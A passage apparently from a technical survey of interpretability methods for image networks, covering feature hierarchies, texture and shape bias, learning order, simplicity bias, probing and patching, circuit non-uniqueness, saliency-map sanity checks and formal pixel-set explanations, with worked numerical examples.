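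The most detailed survey of features in such networks is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). It applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers, and people labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and their parts in later ones. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. The second layer has curve detectors that together cover all directions, as in InceptionV1. A feature in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

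People may find meaning in such pictures because they expect to, so the project included a blind test. Raters, including 16 people from outside the field, judged pictures for autoencoder features and for single units without being told which was which. They found the features easier to interpret than the units in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. They had features such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which the familiar sequence of edges, parts and objects leaves out.

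Pictures of the patches that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that they work well only if the feature is confined to one place. In a transformer, a feature may be active at one patch because of something in another.

Probes avoid the need to interpret pictures. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained probes on each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer that had learned only to classify photographs. One probe predicted whether a patch contained the boundary of an object, which depends mostly on the immediate surroundings. Another estimated the distance to the surface in each patch, a task where perspective and the sizes of objects elsewhere in the picture help. The boundary score below is average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every boundary patch above all the others.

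| Layer | Boundary score (higher is better) | Distance error in metres (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before attention) | 0.456 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 |

With random weights, the boundary score stayed at about 0.60 and the distance error at about 1.1 metres, so most of the improvement came from training. The table doesn't support Sanghavi's conclusion that distance peaks two to three layers after boundaries, because the distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8. Layers 3 and 4 provide better evidence that boundaries, the local property, came first, but only by about one layer. At layer 3, the boundary score had made 96% of its total gain and the distance estimate only 20%, but at layer 4 the distance error was down to 0.89 metres, or 95% of its total improvement.

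*Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports a similar order in models that process both images and text. In the early layers, attention had a similarity of about 0.8 to maps of the image's edges, and the similarity declined with depth. By the eighth layer, attention covered whole subjects in the examples shown. But the paper also describes attention in the early layers as erratic, and a simple measure of fine detail located the edges better than attention did.

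### Texture and shape

A unit that responds to pictures of whole dogs may not be responding to their shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and convolutional networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, and the networks mostly by texture. Many researchers took this to mean that convolutional networks recognise surfaces instead of objects.

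Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. The added texture often contained pieces of outline, and it had an advantage because it covered the background as well as the object. People chose their answers from icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them to destroy the overall or the local shape, or smoothed away the texture while keeping most edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

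| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The ResNet with basic training loses some accuracy on images without texture, but far more when their local shapes are broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The shuffled squares also have artificial edges, which may themselves lower accuracy. Some modern training methods cover or mix parts of the training images, which could improve networks' results on this test without changing the cues they use on ordinary photographs.

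The column for nine squares matters most for the usual account of the layers. Even the weakest network in the table keeps 83% of its accuracy when the parts of an object are in the wrong places. It could be adding up evidence from the parts without using their arrangement, so a unit that seems to detect whole objects may detect a collection of parts. People also did well on these pictures, so a high score doesn't prove that a network ignores arrangement.

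What a network relies on also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet design on medical and satellite images. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical sets, and the network relied more on texture in satellite images than in ordinary photographs.

### Where a readable hierarchy appears

The clearest hierarchies appear in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on large collections of photographs. Transformers develop a similar order without being limited to small patches, so convolution can't be the whole reason. The photographs probably contribute a lot, because a dog can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. A fixed template for the whole image is therefore of little use, while detectors for fur, eyes and snouts work for many dogs and often for other animals.

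Intermediate features are much less useful to a network trained on MNIST. The digits are already scaled and centred, and even a network without hidden layers reads most of them correctly. Blobs, whole-digit templates and the distance of ink from the edge are all useful under these conditions. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels, their bilinear network developed copies of the same pattern at several positions. A convolutional network wouldn't need these copies, because it applies the same weights at every position. A digit-reading network therefore seems most likely to develop general stroke detectors if it is convolutional and its training digits aren't centred.

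Training methods have a separate effect, and the evidence for it is better controlled. With the network's design unchanged, noise made the eigenvectors for digits more readable, and a modern training procedure more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when the local shapes in its input images were broken up. The comparison between digits and photographs is much weaker evidence, because the networks also differed in size, design and number of classes. Separating these causes would require training the same convolutional network on centred and uncentred digits and examining its layers with the same methods.

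## The order in which features are learned during training

Researchers test whether a network learns coarse features before fine ones by saving copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and giving each copy the same tests. The tests can involve sorting images into broad or specific classes, or use images from which a filter has removed some detail. If an early checkpoint can tell animals from vehicles but not one breed of dog from another, the network learned the broad distinction first.

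The order in which a network learns features during training is separate from the order of features through its layers. Even a network with a single hidden layer can learn broad distinctions before subtle ones.

### Broad classes before specific ones

A network can get a broad category right by luck more often than a specific one, so a fair comparison needs a control. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, trained networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and tested them after every epoch, or pass through the training data. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to sort the classes into three groups, with 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else. Training used only the 1,000 classes. In testing, mistaking one breed of dog for another counted as an error on the specific test but not on the broad one. As a control, they also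 sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

With these sizes, a wrong answer falls into the right random group with a probability of about 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08² = 0.44. ResNet-50 identified the specific class correctly 79% of the time, so it should score about 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.44 = 88% on the random groups. It scored 87.6% on those and 97.7% on the real groups. It reached 95% of its final accuracy after 6 epochs for the real groups and 64 for the random ones. Chance raises the score equally for both groupings, so ResNet-50 must learn the real groups earlier because of what their classes have in common.

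The head start shrinks as the groups get smaller. For the animal classes alone, ResNet-50 needed this many epochs to reach 95% of its final accuracy:

| Number of groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

Malashin and colleagues found the same order in a vision transformer and, more weakly, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with only five classes per group. They suggest that related classes share features, so training corrects the detectors for those features more often. Related classes may also share backgrounds. Animals, for example, are often photographed outdoors, so a network could do well on the broad test early without having learned anything about animals' bodies. The test also needs an agreed grouping of the classes, which the ten digits don't have.

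### Amplitude before phase

Another way to measure learning order is to change the images. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times its stripes repeat across the image. Its amplitude is the contrast between its light and dark stripes, and its phase is their position.

One row of pixels through a thin, vertical 1 has full ink in column p and 27 blank pixels. The waves that add up to this row all have the same amplitude, and the wave that repeats k times has the phase −2πkp/28. If the stroke moves one column, the amplitudes stay the same and the phase of each wave changes by about 13k degrees. The ink appears in column p because all the waves peak together only there. With random phases, the same waves would add up to noise along the whole row. An edge also depends on many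 waves lining up in one place, so the phases hold information about edges.

Amplitudes contain less information. Turning a 6 upside down to make a 9 leaves every amplitude the same, so only the phases distinguish the two digits. The amplitudes determine how pixels are related in pairs. For any distance and direction, one can multiply each pixel by the pixel that far away in that direction and add up the products, treating opposite edges of the frame as joined. The amplitudes fix all these totals, so the totals are the same for both digits.

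In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small fully connected network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. During training they tested it on ordinary patches and on patches that combined the Fourier amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other. They labelled each mixed patch as the fabric that supplied its amplitudes. Once the network began to improve, it did about equally well on both sets, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the mixed patches than on the ordinary ones, which shows that it had begun to use phases. People rely mostly on phases, so a picture with the amplitudes of a snake photograph and the phases of a bird photograph looks like a noisy bird.

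This result may not carry over directly to MNIST. A thread can lie anywhere in a patch of cloth, so the average of many patches is almost plain grey. But MNIST digits are centred, so the average 0 is a recognisable ring, whose shape depends on phases as well as amplitudes. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, networks first learn differences between class averages, then relations between pairs of inputs, then relations among larger groups. A digit-reading network can therefore use some phase information from the start, because the class averages contain it. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same progression from pairs to larger groups in image generators trained on CIFAR-10.

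Phases can be very hard to learn on their own. Ricci and colleagues proved that a single unit with N inputs needs on the order of N³ examples when it is trained on artificial data in which all waves are equally strong on average and only the phases differ between the classes. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million examples for a patch of 256 pixels. Real images are easier because their amplitudes fall as frequency rises, roughly as 1/f. When the group set all amplitudes in the cloth patches to one, the network took much longer to start learning. When they gave both fabrics the same natural amplitudes, it started much sooner, even though the amplitudes no longer helped to tell the fabrics apart. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, behaved the same way on photographs. The theoretical explanation for the faster start depends on the unit finding the strongest waves first,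 and is still partly conjecture.

### Why strong directions come first

A linear model shows why strength matters. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the two inputs are uncorrelated, average zero and have variances λ₁ and λ₂. Let gᵢ be the gap between a weight and its best value. Theodosis gives the formula for how gradient descent on the squared error shrinks these gaps. For each input separately, it becomes

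gᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ gᵢ(0) ≈ gᵢ(0) e^(−t/τᵢ), with τᵢ = 1/(ηλᵢ),

where t is the number of steps and η is the step size. The time constant τᵢ is the number of steps in which the gap shrinks to about 37% of its starting value.

With variances of 1 and 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the time constants are 10 and 1,000 steps. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the first gap remains, compared with 95% of the second. Larger steps can't remove the imbalance, because with a step size above 2 the first weight would overshoot by more each time. The variance of an input doesn't depend on how useful the input is. In a handwritten 4, the few pixels that close the top vary little compared with large areas of ink, yet they may be all that distinguishes it from a 9.

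A second linear layer exaggerates the difference. If one number a serves as the weight in both layers, the combined weight is b = a². Gradient descent changes b at a speed proportional to b, so large weights grow quickly while small ones stay small for a long time. Real networks aren't linear, but Theodosis describes an experiment in which a linear classifier could account for all of a network's performance up to a certain point in training.

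Researchers call the general preference for simple patterns simplicity bias. Spectral bias is the narrower tendency to learn functions that change slowly with the input before those that change quickly. Frequency here refers to how the output changes with the input, but people often confuse it with the frequency of stripes in an image. Malashin and colleagues tested whether image frequencies explain why networks learn broad classes first. They blurred the test images, which removes high frequencies, and found that networks relied on low frequencies no more at the start of training than at the end. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour simple patterns only because they are common, and that common patterns in natural data tend to be simple.

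### A photograph that networks ignore

A preference for simple features can do more than delay the learning of complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a task called MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image has a digit above a photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to determine the label.

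After training on 50,000 such images, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits cut accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, while replacing the photographs didn't change it. Every network they tried ignored the photographs, although one, GoogLeNet, got 95.4% right when trained on photographs alone. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered images helped. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and more complex features could give 100%.

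The linear model shows why longer training doesn't help. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the digit supplies y, and the photograph supplies only 0.1y. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes the digit's weight ten times as much as the photograph's. The error reaches zero when the weights are about 0.99 and 0.099, and training then stops changing them. At that point the photograph contributes 0.1 × 0.099, or about 1% of the output.

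More data may not help either. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to finding the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and its mistakes add 0.5 bits per example, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits and its mistakes add 0.1 bits per example. The complex rule gives the shorter message only when there are more than 2,500 examples. In MNIST-CIFAR the simple rule makes almost no mistakes, so on this theory the complex rule would hardly ever give the shorter message.

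Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a network use the photograph without telling it which feature it had neglected. The method trains a small fully connected network, then splits each of its weight grids into

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each v is a pattern in the layer's input, each u is the pattern it produces in the output, and σ is the strength of the connection. A new network then starts from scratch, but training can't use the three strongest input patterns from the previous one. Each further round blocks three more.

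In the first round, the two strongest patterns in the first layer detected the digits and put almost no weight on the photograph. Replacing each test digit with the digit from the other class raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error rate to more than 70%. By then, the method had blocked much of the information about the digits. The networks had largely replaced one feature with the other instead of learning to use both well, and they made more mistakes on ordinary test images.

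The method didn't work for larger networks. On a test of how well features learned from ImageNet transfer to CIFAR-100, a group of networks trained this way scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for a group whose networks differed from one another only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects the networks found the same features again in a different arrangement. Penalising each new network for having representations similar to those of earlier ones raised the score to 35.7%, but this approach did not improve language models.

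### Low-frequency shortcuts

MNIST-CIFAR is artificial, but a similar problem occurs with real images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, in which fine, repeated patterns matter more than outlines. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, even though the images contained less information.

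The removed low frequencies mostly contained shading and camera effects. Networks trained on the full images had relied heavily on them, although the higher frequencies better indicated the class. When Şirin and colleagues added artificial fog to the test images, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 40%. Results were mixed with blur, which damages high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where the outlines of objects matter more, accuracy rose by only 0.6%. These experiments compared finished networks, so they show which features the networks relied on but not when the networks learned them.

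### Where training time and layer order meet

Learning order has some connection to layer depth. *SVCCA* (2017) compared each layer's representation at different checkpoints with its final one and found that layers broadly settle in order, starting nearest the input. *Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights* (2017) found that the first layer's weights reached their final values soonest on three datasets, including MNIST. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* links this pattern to spectral bias, reporting that early layers learn faster and tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the function.

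The pattern has exceptions, and its cause is unclear. Theodosis points out that in the *SVCCA* results, the two layers closest to the output also settled early. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) found that the early layers of ResNet-18 changed greatly for a long time before settling. Two studies of the Pythia language models disagree about the timing. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase, whereas *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), using a different measure, found that the first two layers settled only in the last third of training and the other layers never settled. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) adds that an early layer may stop changing because it has reached a good state, or only because the gradients that reach it have become too small.

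A layer that settles early needn't contain small or simple features. The first layer of a fully connected digit reader could settle before the others and still consist of blobs as large as the digit. Networks also don't learn broad classes in the early layers and specific ones in the later layers. Malashin and colleagues trained probes on several layers of ResNet-50 at different checkpoints, and the later layers were better for distinguishing both broad and specific classes throughout training. Early in training, the network could separate animals from artefacts but couldn't yet distinguish many of the individual classes, and it already needed its later layers to separate animals from artefacts.

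## Tests of whether an explanation of a network is right

A claim such as "this layer detects strokes" can be true in a weak sense and false in a stronger one. It may mean only that the layer contains information about strokes, so that a program given just the layer's outputs can tell whether a digit has a bar across the top. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that its answer changes when the information does. A further claim is that someone understands how the layer gets from pixels to the bar and how later layers get from the bar to a 7. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, and that finding a part the network depends on doesn't show what the part does.

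### Decoding what is present

A probe tests whether information about a property is present in a layer by predicting the property from the layer's outputs, which is called decoding. Successful decoding shows little about whether the network uses that information. A probe could probably decode the thickness of the pen from an early layer of any digit reader, though thickness has no bearing on which digit was written. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding about the brain. Researchers could decode the category of a picture from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

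Decoding can also succeed by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. Even with all of BERT's weights set at random, a probe on its layers could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

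As a remedy, it proposes repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. With 20 copies, the chance that the trained network scores higher than all of them by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

### Removing and swapping activations

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Finding out whether a network uses a unit requires changing the unit's output (its activation) and checking whether the network's answer changes.

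The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit by setting its output to zero. The unit may never output zero for real digits, so some researchers instead use its average output or its output for another image. The choice of replacement value can change the result of the test.

Swapping, or activation patching, is more precise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the network. For a digit reader, the first run could use an image of a 7, and the second the same image with the bar erased, which the network reads as a 1. The program records every unit's output in both runs. In the third run, it feeds in one of the two images but gives a chosen unit the output it had for the other. If the network reads the 7 as a 1 when the unit gets its value from the barless image, the unit's original value was necessary for reading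 the 7. If the network reads the barless image as a 7 when the unit gets its value from the 7, that value was enough to restore the answer.

Both kinds of test can mislead when a network does the same job twice. A small network for XOR shows how. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

b₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The output is ½(a₁ − 2a₂ + b₁ + b₂), and the network's answer is "yes" if the output is above ¼.

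| Inputs | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both a units lowers the output from 1 to ½ when the inputs differ, but every answer stays right. Removing both b units instead has the same effect. Removing all four units makes the network always answer "no", yet a test that removed one pair at a time and checked only the answers would suggest that the network uses neither pair. Removing a₂ alone causes an error, because the output for (1, 1) becomes 1, and removing a₁ as well corrects it.

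Several parts of a network can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. It is common in large networks, where later layers partly make up for a missing component. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The effect of an intervention depends on both the part removed and how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance what operation a part is supposed to perform, then checking which later quantities change, in which direction, and which stay the same.

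### A digit task with a hidden rule

An explanation is easiest to check when someone already knows the answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper made up a rule that labelled about half of MNIST images "true" and the rest "false", trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and challenged others to work out the rule from the network. The network labelled about 96% of test images correctly.

The rule depended on one hidden image, a particular handwritten 1. It labelled a digit "true" if the digit was very similar to this target or to its negative, which has ink and paper swapped. Similarity here means the cosine similarity between the two images' lists of pixels. The negative is almost entirely ink, so no MNIST digit looks like it, but a digit resembles it somewhat if its ink avoids the target's strokes. A round 0 can do this because its middle is empty where the 1 would be.

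In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found the rule by hand, then tested their explanation with interventions and causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network's behaviour should be preserved. Casper confirmed the rule. According to Pearce and colleagues, the solution required a combination of methods, several non-trivial insights, knowledge of the dataset, and a hint about what to look for.

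Pearce and colleagues later trained a bilinear network on the same task and applied their eigenvector method to the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue, and the other eigenvalues were close to zero. Plotted as an image, this eigenvector is blue where the target has ink and red around it, so its squared term is large for images like the target or its negative. A bias then subtracts a constant that sets how similar an image must be to count as "true". Two weaker eigenvectors mostly fitted chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with more regularisation.

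Here the rule could be read from the weights alone, without the dataset or a hint. But the task suits the method unusually well. A rule that treats an image and its negative alike is nearly a squared sum, which is what a bilinear layer computes. The method doesn't work on Casper's original network, so it couldn't confirm the solution found by hand.

A network also doesn't always learn the rule used to label its data. Casper's second challenge used a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain how the transformer works but argue that it never learned the labelling rule, so the rule was impossible to recover from it in practice. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper counts the challenge as solved "with some reservations". Even the digit network's outputs differed from its labelling rule on about 4%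 of test images, so the rule can describe that network's computation only approximately.

### Thousands of valid circuits

When the right explanation isn't known, researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the network's behaviour with the rest of the network removed. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether this and other common criteria lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

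One approach is to look first for circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour, and then for interpretations of each circuit, which assign a logical step to each unit. In a tiny network trained on XOR, a very simple logical function, this approach yielded 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

The four-unit network above shows where such numbers come from. There are 16 ways to keep or remove its four units, and six of them leave every answer right. Some of the six are hardly separate explanations, since they only add spare units to a smaller circuit. But the two smallest, a₁ with a₂ and b₁ with b₂, have no unit in common. The a units compute "at least one input is 1, but not both", while the b units compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both circuits have two units, so a preference for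 smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them.

A unit can be read in more than one way because it outputs a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "true". The unit a₁ outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. With a cutoff between 0 and 1 it computes "at least one", and with a cutoff between 1 and 2 it computes "both". In the circuit of a₁ and a₂, only the first reading works, because a₂ already computes "both" and if a₁ did too, the circuit could not detect a single 1. With all four units, either reading works, because b₁ and b₂ determine the answer by themselves.

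Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each could be running. They found that several algorithms fitted the same network, and that one algorithm could fit in several places.

They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The number of candidate circuits doubles with each added connection, so they searched only the last layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. A researcher who finds one circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour may therefore have found one of thousands that would pass the same test. Valid circuits can overlap heavily, though, so the count alone doesn't show that there are 3,209 incompatible accounts of how the network reads digits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that the tiny networks still had many incompatible circuits when the circuits were required to be minimal,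 and that random networks had them too.

Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five of the Pythia language models for the task of supplying the next word when a sequence of words starts to repeat. They varied how common the words were but kept the task the same. The circuits had different connections for common and rare words, and differed even between repeated runs under the same conditions. Still, the circuits seemed to carry out the same computation. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

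As a control, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests did detect the difference in those models. They also found that a lenient way of testing circuits, which keeps every selected component's outgoing connections, could make a circuit seem as much as 85 percentage points more accurate than it was.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could defensibly make in more than one way, and concludes that evidence from circuits is not robust to such variation. It also discusses the consequences for explanations filed with regulators, since two honest analysts could submit different accounts of the same system.

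### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this with constructive empiricism, the view in philosophy of science that a theory need only get the observable facts right. By this standard, the features found by a sparse autoencoder can be useful for prediction and control whether or not they are the network's "real" concepts.

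This works only as long as the predictions hold, and two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on the next one. If both inputs of the XOR network are ½, the circuit of a units gives "yes" and the circuit of b units gives "no". Nothing in the four original inputs would have warned a user who had chosen the wrong one. (The full network's answer is "yes".)

A second reply is to use a stricter causal test, the interchange intervention. It replaces one unit's value with the value that unit has on another input, then compares the network's new answer with the one the proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose someone explains the XOR network as "at least one, but not both", with a₁ computing "at least one". Copying a₁'s value from (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0) should then change the answer to "no". The answer stays "yes" because b₁ is still active, so the explanation leaves something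 out. Removing the b units and checking the answers had not shown this.

Stricter tests rule out more explanations but don't always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that incompatible explanations can get equally high scores on interchange tests. The results depend heavily on how freely a researcher may translate between activations and the algorithm's steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), a philosophical paper on computational explanation, warns that loose rules for this translation may admit too many claims about what a network represents. A complicated enough translation can do the computation itself.

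Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing an explanation against several different kinds of criteria at once. Hu and colleagues propose something similar, but add that the right level of description is uncertain. Individual autoencoder features can change from one training run to the next while the space they span stays much the same, so an explanation in terms of that space could be stable even when a list of features isn't.

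Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a network is well defined. Even if they are right, many explanations could fit a network equally well. This should most worry someone who believes in one true algorithm, since only evidence that rules out the others could identify it. When the evidence can't do that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

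### Heat maps of important pixels

Many explanations use a heat map, or saliency map, to mark which pixels mattered for an answer, without examining the network's interior. The simplest map colours each pixel by the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly darker. For a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is the two weights.

A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so it can miss a pixel's importance. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both pixels have full ink, a value of 1. A slight change to either pixel has no effect because the total of 2 is well above the cap. The gradient map is blank, although erasing both pixels would cut the score from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the pixel's ink. Here the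 gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each pixel gets ½.

Heat maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture, but an outline is weak evidence that a map explains the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several heat-map methods with an edge detector, a simple program that uses the picture but not the network. The edge detector's pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps.

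"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests for heat maps. The first is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and remake the heat map after each step. The second is to train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels don't depend on the images, the network can't learn from them what a 0 looks like. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

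Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. It failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM, because randomising the weights left the maps almost unchanged. When the network was trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a 0 as evidence for the network's answer.

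Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result, because randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer but left the outline of the object visible. This is almost inevitable on MNIST. The method multiplies by the ink in each pixel, so blank pixels always get zero and the map takes the shape of the digit whatever the weights are. Seeing strokes in the map is therefore not evidence that the network attends to them.

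Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome may have depended on the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for a trained network and also a natural result for a random one. The method isn't necessarily at fault if the two networks produce similar maps.

To test this, they built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, so each must have used the object it was trained to name. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted that object, and their maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

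Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned, at least when an image contains something to ignore. But Yona and Greenfeld compared their example maps largely by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Their objection also doesn't make heat maps of ordinary digits more informative, since nobody can learn what training achieved from a map that looks the same for trained and random weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation tests are a weak filter. Any useful method should pass them, but passing gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

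### Proofs about sets of pixels

A formal explanation replaces the heat map with a set of pixels and a proof that the network's answer stays the same if those pixels keep their values, however the others change within a stated limit. The full set of 784 pixels always qualifies, so only small sets are informative. A set is minimal if removing any one pixel would allow the answer to change.

For example, suppose an image has three pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.05, and the score for 7 leads the score for 1 by 0.12. In the worst case, changing the first pixel reduces the lead by 0.10, and changing the second or third reduces it by 0.05. Any one pixel can vary safely, but all three together could reduce the lead by 0.20 and change the answer. Holding the first pixel fixed guarantees the answer, because the other two can reduce the lead by only 0.10 in total. Holding the second and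 third fixed also guarantees it. Both sets are minimal, though they share no pixel and one is twice the size of the other, so formal explanations aren't unique either.

A minimal set is usually found by starting with every pixel fixed and freeing them one at a time, keeping a pixel free if a verifier, a program that proves such guarantees, confirms that the network's answer still cannot change. This is slow, and the result depends on the order. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. It computes an upper limit on how much each pixel could help each rival digit, then frees the pixels with the smallest effects, stopping before their combined worst case could let a rival catch up with the network's answer. With those pixels settled, it calculates tighter limits and tries to free more. Because the limits overestimate the pixels' effects, the fixed set may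 still contain unnecessary pixels, which a slower exact method can remove at the end.

Boumazouza and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a limit of 0.05 per pixel, on a scale where full ink is 1. Their averages exclude images whose answer was already safe with every pixel free. For a fully connected network, the minimal sets averaged 224 pixels, compared with 280 for VERIX+, the best earlier method. For a convolutional network, they averaged 114 pixels, compared with 160, and took 34 seconds each instead of 57.

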